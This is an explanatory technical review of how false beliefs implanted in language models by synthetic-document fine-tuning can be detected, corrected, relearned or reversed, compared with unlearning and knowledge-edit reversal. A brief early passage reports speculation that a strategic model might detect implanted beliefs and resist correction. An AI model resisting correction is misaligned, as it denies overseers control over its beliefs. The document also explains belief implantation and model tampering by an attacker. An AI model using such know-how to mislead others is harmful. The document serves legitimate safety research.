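Corrective documents would therefore probably make cakes look like a recently learned topic in both a corrected model and its clean control. It is harder to predict whether the model would also keep a record of which claim about cakes came first. In another experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues included every person in two training stages but used different questions in each. A probe identified a question's stage only about 60 percent of the time, and it could not do even that after mixed training. Correction resembles this experiment more closely, because cakes appear in both the false and the true documents. However, the two stages did not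 contradict each other, and the paper leaves contradictory training for future work.

The model itself might be able to use these traces. After some extra training, a model could report with about 80 percent accuracy which of two training stages a name came from. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that a strategic model might use such information to detect implanted beliefs and resist them. By the same reasoning, it might also resist the correction, which is the more recent of the two changes.

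### Neighbouring beliefs and truth in general

The forum study *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used a mass-mean probe to measure how far an implanted belief affects related ones. It trained Llama 3 models on three false claims and tested 20 statements that each claim should make more likely, along with their negations and unrelated statements.

In the 3-billion-parameter model, training on the cake claim raised the probe's probability for the claim from 0.27 to 0.80, and for related statements from 0.48 to 0.75. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the claim's probability rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but the probability for related statements went from 0.47 to 0.45. Related beliefs did change in the larger model when the false claim was that mathematics varies by location. So a developer can't assume that related beliefs will change with the main one, and should test them separately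 after correction.

The study also tested 40 plainly true or false statements, such as the claim that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. The gap between the probe's average probabilities for the true and false statements shows how well it separates truth from falsehood in general.

| Fine-tuning data | Gap, 3B model | Gap, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| False: cakes | 0.76 | 0.78 |
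| False: a new dwarf planet | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| False: mathematics varies by location | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Travel-booking dialogues | Not tested | 0.88 |
| Helpful assistant conversations | Not tested | 0.89 |
| Mathematics problems | Not tested | 0.75 |

The false documents narrowed the gap in every case, even with a new probe fitted after training. The study concludes that false facts specifically make truth harder to separate from falsehood. However, the mathematics problems narrowed the gap more than the cake documents did, which counts against that conclusion. A better control would be synthetic documents of the same types with true content, which the study did not include. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the falsehood or the unfamiliar text narrows the gap, and whether true documents about cakes would widen it again.

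### Comparing four models

To interpret any of these measurements on a corrected model, a developer needs to compare that model with the base model from before any of this training, the implanted model, and a corrected clean control. Results might look like this invented example, where the last column counts cake-related words among the 20 most probable words from each model's activation difference with the base model.

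| Model | Truth margin $B$ | Cake-related words |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.0 | Not applicable |
| Implanted | −1.0 | 14 |
| Corrected | 1.2 | 12 |
| Corrected clean control | 2.3 | 11 |

Comparing the corrected model only with the base model would be misleading in both columns. The 12 cake-related words would look like a large residue, but the clean control, which never learned the falsehood, has 11. The comparison would also understate the corrected model's shortfall on the truth margin, which is 0.8 relative to the base model but 1.1 relative to the control. The control's margin is higher than the base model's because training on true documents strengthened the truth there too.

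Running a test on the implanted model shows whether the test can detect the false belief. If the implanted model's truth margin were close to the base model's, a good margin after correction would not be evidence that the belief had been removed.

A developer should apply the base model's probe to all four models and also fit a new probe in each, since fine-tuning can shift the direction that represents truth. After checking every probe on unrelated statements in the same format as the cake questions, the developer can use it to score statements of 350°F, statements of 450°F, related claims about topics such as how bakeries should maintain their ovens, and a set of plainly true and false statements. As with the tests of reasoning, the developer should do this for at least three training runs.

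An adversarial probe needs many facts, so a single false belief about cake is not enough. A developer could implant 20 falsehoods and 20 truths in one model, as Slocum and colleagues did, and then train it on true documents about all 40 subjects. The probe would try to separate the 20 truths that a falsehood had once overwritten from the 20 that had never been overwritten, with some facts held out for testing. Both groups would have had the same amount of synthetic training at the same time, so the probe should not be able to separate them by topic or training order. To rule out differences between the two sets of facts, the developer could swap their roles in a second model.

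If the corrected model and its control still differ, steering could help show whether the difference reflects the false belief. The developer would average the difference between their activations on text about baking, then add that average to the control's activations while it writes a recipe. If the control starts to recommend hotter ovens, some of the false belief has probably survived in the corrected model, but if it only mentions cakes more often, the difference concerns the topic. A negative result would be weaker evidence, because an average can miss traces that appear only in certain contexts or in other layers. A relearning test might still find those traces.

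## Checking whether the false belief comes back, and the comparison with unlearning

A corrected model could pass every test of its answers, reasoning and activations and still return to the false belief about 450°F after a little more training. The closest research is on unlearning, where unlearned knowledge often returns after brief retraining.

Implanting a false belief resembles unlearning because both stop a model from giving a true answer. Wang and colleagues used SDF as an unlearning method by teaching models false information about hazardous topics. Corrective training suppresses the false answer instead.

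| Training | Answer it suppresses | What might bring that answer back |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | The unwanted truth | Retraining on the same text or similar text |
| Implanting the cake belief | 350°F | Corrective documents |
| Correcting the cake belief | 450°F | Leftover false documents, or text that resembles them |

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how easily a model can be retaught a false SDF belief after it has been corrected. The evidence below comes from unlearning and ordinary forgetting, so any conclusion about corrected beliefs is an inference.

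### Relearning savings

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described savings in 1885: people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. For a corrected model, the relearning savings are

$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{corrected}}}{N_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $N$ is the number of false documents a model needs to reach a fixed level of belief. The clean control must have had the same corrective training. Savings of zero mean that having held the belief before gives no advantage, and savings close to one mean that it returns almost immediately.

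Suppose a developer trains one corrected model and three clean controls on newly written false cake documents. After every 250 documents, the developer asks each model open questions about baking, and stops training it when half its answers fit 450°F. The controls need 4,500, 5,000 and 5,500 documents, and the corrected model needs 2,000, which is 60 percent fewer than the average control (1 − 2,000/5,000). Individual controls differ from their average by up to 10 percent, so a 10 percent difference between the corrected model and that average could be chance.

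The number of documents first used to implant the false belief would be a worse baseline, because that training started from a model that had not read the corrective documents. Those documents may have made 450°F harder to teach.

Savings of 60 percent don't necessarily mean that a hidden memory of the falsehood survived. The corrected model may simply start closer to the false answer. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, corrected models had median margins as low as 4.5, while the lowest median for clean controls was 12.9. In the simplified formula for corrective training, a step on the false answer lowers the margin $m$ by $2\eta\,\sigma(m)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the logistic function. The number of steps needed to bring the margin from $M$ down to zero is then about

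$$n(M) = \frac{1}{2\eta}\int_0^M \left(1 + e^{-m}\right) dm = \frac{M + 1 - e^{-M}}{2\eta}.$$

This gives $5.5/(2\eta)$ for a margin of 4.5 and $13.9/(2\eta)$ for a margin of 12.9. The savings are about 60 percent and come entirely from the head start. A developer should count the head start when estimating how easily the belief could return, but has to remove it when checking for something the margin doesn't measure.

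*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) accounts for differences in starting point by measuring how far each model moves from its own. Let $L(u)$ be the log odds of the answer being taught after $u$ training updates. Zhou averages the gain $L(u) - L(0)$ over the checkpoints at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates, then subtracts the control's average from the average for the model that had previously learned the fact. In the simplified formula, two models that both strongly favour 350°F move towards 450°F at nearly the same speed at first. If the corrected model moved clearly faster, something other than its margin would have to explain the difference.

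Zhou tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with invented facts, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium." One version of the model learned the fact. A second saw both names equally often, but never in the same statement. A third learned a wrong element for Myrorak. Zhou rotated the facts so that each was used in all three ways, then trained all the versions on the same long series of new facts. This training made the first version partly forget what it had learned.

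When Zhou then taught the original fact to the first two versions, the one that had known it before gained 0.177 more in log odds, averaged over three training runs. The difference was clearly above zero in each run. This advantage was equivalent to about 0.7 of an update, or 18 percent of the roughly four updates needed for a fact the model had never seen. The version with the wrong element had no detectable advantage over the second version (−0.002), so practice at answering questions about Myrorak's element probably doesn't explain the first version's advantage.

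The advantage was largest after about two updates and had almost disappeared by the sixteenth. A developer who tests only every 250 documents could miss an effect this brief, so the first checkpoints should be close together. The savings stayed about the same while the amount of forgetting changed considerably, so the model's answers before relearning were a poor predictor of the savings.

Zhou's models forgot a fact while learning unrelated ones, whereas a corrected model has learned an answer that contradicts the false belief. The clean control in the cake test is most like Zhou's third version, because both have learned a competing answer. Models that had known the fact before needed 24 percent fewer updates to learn it than that version did. Zhou treats this figure as an upper bound, because the competing answer may have slowed the third version down. The cake test could have the same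 problem if the clean control was trained on many more true documents than the corrected model.

A corrected model might also be easier to mislead about anything, since SDF can weaken a model's ability to tell real entities from fictional ones. Zhou's rotation suggests a way to distinguish this general weakness from a trace of the specific falsehood. A developer could teach one model that cakes bake at 450°F and another that they bake at 250°F, correct both with the same documents, and then train one copy of each model on each falsehood. A general weakness would make both falsehoods easier for both models to learn. If each model relearned its own former falsehood faster than the other model learned it, some trace of that belief must have survived.

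Savings can appear even when a model's performance shows almost no sign of its earlier training. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another. In one example, accuracy on the first language fell to 25.9 percent, compared with 25.4 percent when the model received shuffled input. Models with early exposure to a language still relearned it 14 percent faster than models with no earlier exposure learned it.

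Plantinga and colleagues also looked for the source of this advantage by replacing the models' earliest layers with those of a model that had never been trained on the first language. This removed much or all of the advantage. A developer could likewise replace a corrected model's earliest layers with those of its clean control. But speech models keep sound patterns in their early layers, and there is no particular reason to expect a belief about cakes to persist in the same layers.

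### How much retraining revives unlearned text

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, measured how much retraining it takes to restore unlearned text. Many of their experiments use gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse to make the unwanted text less probable. In one experiment, they applied 100 successive rounds of gradient ascent to Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and its accuracy on the unwanted text fell from 78.9 percent to zero. They then retrained the model on different amounts of three kinds of text. The table gives these amounts relative to the size of the unlearned text.

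| Amount of retraining text | Accuracy after retraining on the unlearned text | After text the model was meant to keep | After unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Training on a tenth of the unlearned text restored most of the lost accuracy. If a corrected belief behaved the same way, a few hundred leftover false documents might bring it back. But training on unrelated text also restored accuracy, which suggests that much of what returned was a general ability to predict text. In a similar experiment with a slightly lower learning rate, unlearning also cut accuracy on text the model was meant to keep, from 65.5 to 6.2 percent. The table has no clean control, so we can't tell recovered memories from new learning.

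Higher learning rates made the damage permanent. With 100 rounds at a learning rate of 0.000005, retraining on the unlearned text raised accuracy from 9.1 to 80.0 percent. At six times that rate, retraining raised it only from zero to 2.1 percent, but the model's accuracy on the text it was meant to keep was also only 1.8 percent. So a developer can't make a correction permanent just by training harder, because training too hard also ruins the model.

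Xu and colleagues found one apparent exception. A method that changes only the most influential weights reduced accuracy on the unwanted text from 78.9 to 27.8 percent, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5 percent. Accuracy on the text to be kept fell less, from 65.5 to 51.4 percent. But they did not retrain this model on the unwanted text itself, which was the most effective way to restore accuracy in the other models.

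Measuring activations can give some warning of what retraining will do. In the permanently damaged Yi models, activations had moved about 12 times as far from the original as in the models that recovered at the lower learning rate. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) examined 398 unlearned models and found that a measure of how accessible the unlearned knowledge remained inside a model predicted how well it would recover. But according to Zhou, this measure doesn't reliably identify which individual facts will return. It might therefore help a developer choose between corrected models, but it could not show that the cake belief was gone from any of them.

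### Text that revives a fact without stating it

Unlearned knowledge can return even when the new training text does not contain it, which researchers call benign relearning. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that similar wording matters more than a shared subject, although the shared subject is a common explanation.

The researchers used a version of Llama 2 7B that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. After making it unlearn 10 of the authors, they tested whether it could still give those authors' full names. They compared retraining on other questions about the same 10 authors, such as where they were born, with retraining on questions asking for the full names of different authors.

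With all three unlearning methods tested, retraining on questions with the same wording revived the names much more effectively than retraining on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions with the same wording restored the names in a few updates. Questions about the same authors restored nothing even after long retraining, even though they contained the authors' names.

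Yoon and colleagues explain this by looking at which tokens unlearning had made less probable. The answers all began with nearly the same phrase, "The full name of the author is", and unlearning suppressed it more than the names that followed. Retraining on other authors restored the phrase, and the names came back with it. When Yoon and colleagues reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning, unlearning suppressed the names themselves, and after 50 steps of it, retraining no longer brought them back.

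This suggests testing a corrected cake belief by training the model on text that resembles the original false documents, whatever its subject. For example, the developer could write synthetic documents about roasting vegetables at 450°F, using the same formats and the same masked tag at the start. The developer would train both the corrected model and a clean control on them, then ask both about cakes. If only the corrected model gave answers closer to 450°F than before, the style of the documents would have revived the false belief. If both did, the new documents would probably have taught them to overuse the number.

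The developer should check the answers throughout this training, because recovery can peak and then decline. Yoon and colleagues found that an earlier benchmark had overstated the effect of subject matter, partly because it tested models only at the end of a pass through the data. They also found that training a LoRA adapter revived knowledge faster than training all the weights, so a relapse test should try both. Their results also support using varied corrective documents, although they varied the unlearning text and did not test correction.

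### The held-out facts test

Measuring relearning savings involves teaching the model the same fact that is being tested. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by splitting the unlearned facts into two groups, retraining the model on one and testing it on the other. The facts have to be independent, so that none can be worked out from the rest. If the model recovers the facts it wasn't retrained on, it must still have contained them.

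Their definition of removal is strict. Suppose a model learned that an organisation was founded in 1948. After unlearning, its weights should differ only by chance from what they would have been if it had learned 1949 instead. By the same standard, a model corrected on the cake belief should contain no clue about whether its false temperature was 450°F or 250°F.

Deeb and Roger made Llama 3 8B unlearn several sets of facts, retrained it on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157 others. They then calculated

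$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}},$$

with both accuracies measured on the untaught questions. One of their unlearning methods comes close to implanting false beliefs. It trains the model on text stating each of the wrong answers to a question.

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method, including training on wrong answers. This suggests that a model can retain a truth even after training on falsehoods that contradict it. But training on wrong answers had lowered accuracy less than the other methods, and it gave the model several contradictory falsehoods for each question. An SDF corpus repeats and explains a single falsehood, so it may make the truth harder to recover.

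The result was different for birth years of invented people, which the model had learned by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35 percent after gradient ascent combined with training on text to be kept, and also after training on wrong answers. This means very little had returned, since the rate doesn't subtract lucky guesses and even a model that knew nothing would be expected to score at least 25 percent with four choices. The recovery rate was still high after a third method, which disrupts the activations that unwanted text produces.

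This second result is encouraging for correction, because a model also learns an implanted belief by fine-tuning. The first result suggests that a model trained to believe cakes should be baked at 450°F should still retain the true temperature, 350°F. The second suggests that the false belief may be less well retained once the model is trained on the truth. But the second result comes from a single set of facts. Little else depends on a birth year, while SDF teaches a whole set of connected claims, which might be harder to remove.

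To check that the test could find hidden facts, Deeb and Roger hid some. They taught a model birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those birth years fell from 98 to 35 percent, and retraining on some of them raised it to 83 percent. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the test might still miss facts that are each hidden in a different part of the model, because recovering one would not help recover the others.

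Roger has suggested a similar test of how deeply false beliefs are implanted. A researcher would teach a model 100 falsehoods, train it to tell truth from falsehood on 50 of them, and test whether it could then do so on the other 50. The equivalent test for corrective training is to train the model on true documents about 50 of the subjects. If it also returned to true beliefs about the other 50, the implanted beliefs would have been shallow, and a developer would not need corrective documents for every falsehood.

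The replay experiments in *Misinformation Without Triggers* do not answer this question, because the replay text did not correct any of the falsehoods. The models therefore had no examples of going back from a false answer to a true one.

Testing whether falsehoods come back requires the reverse procedure. The researcher would correct all 100 beliefs, teach the model 50 of the falsehoods again, and ask about the other 50. Each question should offer the truth, the falsehood the model once believed, and two other falsehoods of similar plausibility. The researcher would also teach a clean control model the same 50 falsehoods and ask it the same questions.

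Suppose the corrected model chooses its former falsehood on 24 of the 50 questions and one of the two new falsehoods on 6. A model that had only learned to give false answers would choose the new ones about twice as often as the old one, because there are two of them. The 24 choices would therefore suggest that specific false beliefs had survived, unless the clean control showed the same preference. If the corrected model instead chose its former falsehood 10 times and a new one 20 times, retraining would have taught it to answer falsely without reviving any particular belief.

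### Where the comparison with unlearning breaks down

Corrective training teaches the model a new answer, 350°F, whereas gradient ascent gives it nothing to replace the old one. This makes one way for the false belief to return less likely. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, the names returned when retraining restored the phrase that introduced them. Corrective documents keep the phrase "preheat the oven to" probable and change the number that follows, so later training on recipes has no suppressed phrase to restore.

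However, training a model to give a replacement answer does not guarantee a lasting change. Xu and colleagues also tested AltPO, an unlearning method that penalises the original answers and rewards alternatives. At a moderate learning rate, AltPO reduced accuracy on the unwanted text from 78.9 to 19.8 percent, but retraining raised it back to 75.9 percent. At a higher learning rate, AltPO reduced it to 4.8 percent and retraining raised it only to 52.4 percent, but AltPO also reduced accuracy on the text to be kept from 65.5 to 11.6 percent.

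False answers may also do little to prevent a model from learning the true ones later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove hazardous biology. They also trained some of the models on false documents about the subject, hoping to make the real information harder to teach. The false documents seemed to slow later learning only slightly, and the researchers found no compelling benefit over filtering alone. The documents often raised the filtered models' scores on tests of the real information.

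O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and that the documents failed to implant coherent false beliefs because each one was written separately. A good SDF corpus starts from a shared universe context, so it might form a stronger barrier. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model trained on true cake documents will resist false ones for long.

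The model's original training also helps correction, but not unlearning. An unlearning method has to suppress knowledge that the model acquired from a vast amount of text, and later training on ordinary text may strengthen that knowledge again. Ordinary recipes, which the model saw in its original training, support correcting the false belief about cake. Original training does not help correct a false belief about an event after the knowledge cutoff, because it included no text about that event.

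If the cake belief returns by accident, the most likely cause is that some of the original false documents remained in a dataset the developer used again. In small experiments, corrected answers have survived later training on unrelated text, but that text did not repeat the false claim. Relearning savings can help a developer decide how carefully to search for leftover false documents. In the earlier example, 2,000 false documents would restore the belief in the corrected model, while a clean control would need about 5,000 to acquire it. If a search missed 3,000 documents, they would be enough to mislead the corrected model again, but not enough to mislead the control.

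## Undoing the change in the weights, and the comparison with knowledge edits

Corrective training leaves the weight changes that implanted the cake belief in place and adds more. A developer might prefer to remove the original changes, which is trivial with a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved before the false training) or a LoRA adapter that hasn't been merged into the weights.

If the adapter has been merged into the weights, so that $W' = W + BA$, but the developer still has the adapter file, they can subtract $BA$ to recover $W$ up to rounding error.

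Both remedies also remove everything else the model learned in the same run. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its customer-service records, and the data accidentally includes documents with false claims about cake. Detaching the adapter would remove both the false belief about cake and the customer-service skills.

Training that came after the false documents is harder to preserve. If it added a change $D$, the weights are $W + BA + D$, and subtracting $BA$ leaves $W + D$. But the model learned $D$ while $BA$ was in place, so the two may depend on each other, and $D$ may even contain some of the false belief if the later data included the model's own answers about baking. It is safer to go back to the checkpoint and repeat the later training without the false documents, which takes as much compute as it did the first time. Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't do any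 of this, because the publisher has released only the final weights.

Most research on undoing a change to a model's weights without the original weights concerns knowledge edits. Researchers worry that an attacker could edit a fact in an open model and republish the altered model.

### How a knowledge edit changes a weight matrix

ROME (rank-one model editing) is a widely used locate-then-edit method. It finds the layers most responsible for recalling facts, then computes a change to one weight matrix in one of them. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of replacing radium with krypton as the element Marie Curie discovered.

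The matrix $W$ belongs to an MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of a layer that processes each token separately. It turns an incoming list of numbers $k$, the key, into an outgoing list $Wk$. When the model reads the last token of "Marie Curie", the key is a particular list $k_*$. ROME searches for an output $t$ that would make the model continue with "krypton", and then adds a matrix built from two vectors:

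$$W' = W + uv^\top, \qquad u = \frac{t - Wk_*}{v \cdot k_*}.$$

For any key, the new output is $W'k = Wk + (v \cdot k)\,u$. For Marie Curie's key, this equals $t$ exactly. For a key nearly perpendicular to $v$, $v \cdot k$ is close to zero and the output barely changes, so a well-chosen $v$ limits the edit's effect on other subjects. Every column of $uv^\top$ is a multiple of $u$, so the matrix has rank one.

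Later methods such as MEMIT and AlphaEdit spread the change over several layers. MEMIT can insert thousands of facts at once. AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that hardly affect the knowledge it is meant to preserve.

A ROME edit is usually very large because it has to outweigh everything else in the model that favours "radium". In GPT-2 XL, an older open model with 1.5 billion parameters, Holmov and colleagues found that the edited layer contributed 0.13 to the answer's score for original facts and 4.55 for edited ones. The model gave its original answers an average probability of 0.045 and the edited answers 0.87.

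### Finding the edit with singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, from the largest to the smallest:

$$M = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

The matrix maps each input direction $v_i$ to an output direction $u_i$ and stretches it by the singular value $\sigma_i$. The $v_i$ have length one and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of the $u_i$.

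Take a tiny matrix with a large edit added to it:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&9\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix} = 10\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} + 3\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Given the input (1, 1), the original matrix returns (3, 1) and the edited one returns (3, 10). The edit makes up most of the largest component, so someone who has only the edited matrix can find the edit there. Deleting that component gives (3, 0), which is close to the original output. The missing 1 came from the part of the original matrix that lay in the same direction as the edit.

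Suppose the edit had added 1 instead of 9. The edited matrix would have 3 and 2 on its diagonal, and its largest component would be the 3, which belongs to the original. Deleting that component would leave 0 and 2, destroying most of the original matrix and keeping the edit. The method therefore depends on the edit being larger than what the model had already learned.

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) checked how well this holds for real ROME edits. They compared the directions in the update with those in each component of the edited matrix, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity between the largest component and the update was 0.98 in GPT-2 XL, 0.77 in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and only 0.20 in Llama 3 8B, where the next three components matched the update better than the largest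 did.

### Removing the dominant directions

To reverse an edit, Youssef and colleagues delete the $k$ largest components of the edited matrix. This doesn't require training, the original weights or knowledge of which fact the attacker changed. They tested the method on 310 ROME edits, one at a time, and counted how often the resulting model's next token matched the original model's.

| Model | Directions removed | Matches the original output | Still gives the edited answer |
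|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J 6B | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

These figures are the best over all values of $k$ tried. A developer without the original model would have to pick $k$ some other way, and the choice matters in Llama 3, where removing only one direction restored 5.5 percent of the outputs.

A matching next token is also a loose standard. One prompt in the Llama 3 test was "Tim Tebow plays", which the edited model had completed with "soccer". The original model continued with "for the New York Mets" and the repaired model with "for the New York Jets". These count as a match because both begin with "for", even though they name different teams.

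Less concentrated edits are harder to remove. For single MEMIT edits, the best match was 55 percent in Qwen2.5 and 75 percent in Mistral 7B. AlphaEdit required removing far more directions from each edited matrix. The best setting removed 475 in GPT-2 XL, for an 81 percent match, and 2,162 of 4,096 in Llama 3, for a 64 percent match.

On six standard language tests, ROME-edited Llama 3 models did as well after the repair as before it. The repair removed only 15 directions from one matrix, so this result is little evidence of how removing 2,162 directions from several matrices would affect performance. The repaired models were also compared with the edited models rather than the original ones, so the comparison could not show whether the edits themselves had done damage.

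### Reversing some edits and keeping others

Deleting the dominant directions removes every edit stored there, including any that the developer wants to keep. To reverse only selected edits, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, multiply each entry of the dominant singular vectors by its own gate, a number between 0 and 1. They train the gates to change the model's answers about selected facts while changing the rest of the matrix's behaviour as little as possible. They assume that the original model is unavailable, so their training target is the output of a model with all the dominant directions removed. Their method can therefore hardly reverse the selected edits more accurately than deleting all of those directions would.

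They also tested a simpler remedy, editing the fact back using AlphaEdit with the same target. In each test they made 100 edits, reversed 50 and checked whether the other 50 were kept. The table shows the results for ROME edits in Llama 3 8B on two standard collections of facts, CounterFact and zsRE. A reversed fact counts as restored if the next token matches the original model's, and one of the other edits counts as kept if the next token still matches the edited model's.

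| Method | CounterFact: restored | CounterFact: other edits kept | zsRE: restored | zsRE: other edits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| Remove all dominant directions | 79% | 31% | 79% | 4% |
| Edit the fact back | 76% | 91% | 61% | 86% |
| Gates | 76% | 84% | 73% | 87% |

The first row shows that on CounterFact, the edited and original models already agreed on 28 percent of the reworded prompts. Most of the 31 percent of other edits "kept" after removing everything therefore reflects this existing agreement.

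Jiang and colleagues found that gates preserved more of the remaining edits than editing back did on zsRE (77 percent against 47 percent in GPT-2 XL). They conclude that gates are better at this in general, but on CounterFact, editing back preserved more of the other ROME edits in all three models they report in detail. They suggest that editing back does more harm when many facts share a subject. The two methods differ little when only one fact has to be reversed. With AlphaEdit edits in GPT-2 XL on zsRE, editing one fact back preserved 97 percent of the others and the gates preserved 95 percent.

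Results were again worse for multi-layer edits. For AlphaEdit edits in Llama 3 on CounterFact, removing all the dominant directions restored only 51 percent of the reversed facts, so these directions were a poor target for both selective methods. The gates restored 50 percent of those facts and kept 57 percent of the other edits.

### Whether an edit erases the original fact or hides it

Holmov and colleagues tried to reverse knowledge edits with a mask that sets some entries of the edited matrix to zero. They trained a single mask on thousands of edits, then tested it on new ones. For edits made with ROME, the mask zeroed 10 percent of the matrix in GPT-2 XL and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and 15 percent in Qwen2.5 7B. On the new edits, the original answer became more probable than the edited one in 82 percent of cases for GPT-2 XL, 79 percent for Llama and 68 percent for Qwen. The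 masked model's top prediction matched the original model's in 77, 72 and 66 percent of cases, in the same order.

The mask's effect on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, varied. In GPT-2 XL, ROME had raised perplexity on ordinary text from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. In Llama 3.2, MEMIT had raised it from 9.5 to 10.8, and the mask raised it further, to 12.5.

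Training the mask requires the original model's outputs, so the method is poorly suited to someone who has lost the original. But an investigator could train a mask on a public model, using edits made for the purpose, and then apply it to a tampered copy of that model.

A mask trained on other facts contains nothing about Marie Curie, so if it brings back "radium", the word must come from what remains of the model. Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits suppress facts without erasing them. They attribute the suppression to attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. The edit writes such a strong signal that attention in later layers responds mostly to it, while the later MLPs behave much as before. When they kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent, so the masked weights matter for making edits as well as for keeping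 them.

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, changed only the input, not the edited weights. They trained a prefix of 16 vectors, which take the place of words at the start of the prompt, to make an edited model give its original answers to 1,000 questions. They then tested the prefix on 1,000 other edited facts. Averaged over three models and five editing methods, the edited model's top prediction matched the pre-edit model's for 80.1 percent of these facts, compared with 73.1 percent for the mask. The figure was 49.0 percent for a prefix of ordinary text tokens, which anyone can type into a chat window, although finding such a prefix requires access to the weights.

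In unedited models, the prefix raised the share of factual prompts answered correctly from 35.8 to 55.1 percent on average, so some of the recovery in edited models may come from better general recall. The prefix may also favour answers that are common in the training set. Baser and colleagues found that it weakened the edit's signal about as much for facts it failed to recover as for those it recovered, which leaves the mechanism unclear.

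The remaining fifth of the facts may still be in the model. In *How to Make LLMs Forget*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained similar tokens to make models ignore a false fact stated in the prompt. The tokens restored only a little over 80 percent of the original answers, even though the weights had not changed and the original knowledge was therefore intact. A learned prefix can evidently fail to recover knowledge the model still has.

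### How later fine-tuning erodes edits

Edits can also fade when someone trains the model on something else. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned edited models on unrelated tasks in 254 configurations. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits from zsRE, Llama 2 gave the edited answer 93.23 percent of the time. LoRA fine-tuning on commonsense questions reduced this to 50.45 percent, and fine-tuning all the weights reduced it to 24.36 percent. The effect depends heavily on the model and the method. With 1,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-J, fine-tuning all the weights reduced the success rate only from 99.10 to 98.74 percent.

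The choice of which layers to train also affects how many edits survive. With 100 AlphaEdit edits from CounterFact in Llama 2, training every layer left the edits' success rate at 98 percent, while training only the edited layers reduced it to 66 percent. Training only the edited layers also taught the new task less well, with a score of 65 instead of 82. Cheng and colleagues were surprised to find that training only the other layers also removed many edits, leaving the success rate at 72 percent. By contrast, Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that edits in GPT-2 XL survived better when the training avoided the edited layer. They used different editing methods and made one edit at a time, which may account for the disagreement.

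When an edit fades, the model rarely produces the true answer instead. Wen and Zhang edited GPT-2 XL so that it output Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, then trained it on web text filtered to remove every passage containing the prompt's main words.

| Stage | Most probable answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | Microsoft 0.258, Nokia 0.201 |
| After the edit | Apple 0.992, Nokia 0.004 |
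| After 0.4 passes over the text | Apple 0.297, Intel 0.179 |
| After 2 passes | Intel 0.247, Nokia 0.147 |

Microsoft never returned to the top three answers. Across 50 edits, the model usually switched to another answer of the same type, and Wen and Zhang take this as a sign that ROME had erased the original fact.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the reversal experiments, in which removing 11 directions restored 94.5 percent of the outputs in the same model. More probably, unrelated training disturbs the edit enough to break the link to "Apple" but leaves a strong signal at the subject's position that still suppresses "Microsoft". There is no reason to expect training on web text to remove that signal. The equivalent for the cake belief would be a model that moves from 450°F to 400°F.

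### What carries over to SDF

SDF and knowledge editing can produce the same wrong answer to a direct question, but they change the model in different ways, which affects how a developer could reverse the change.

| | Knowledge edit | SDF belief |
|---|---|---|
| Where the change sits | One MLP matrix for ROME, about five for MEMIT and AlphaEdit | Every matrix the training updates, with up to 64 directions in each for the usual adapter |
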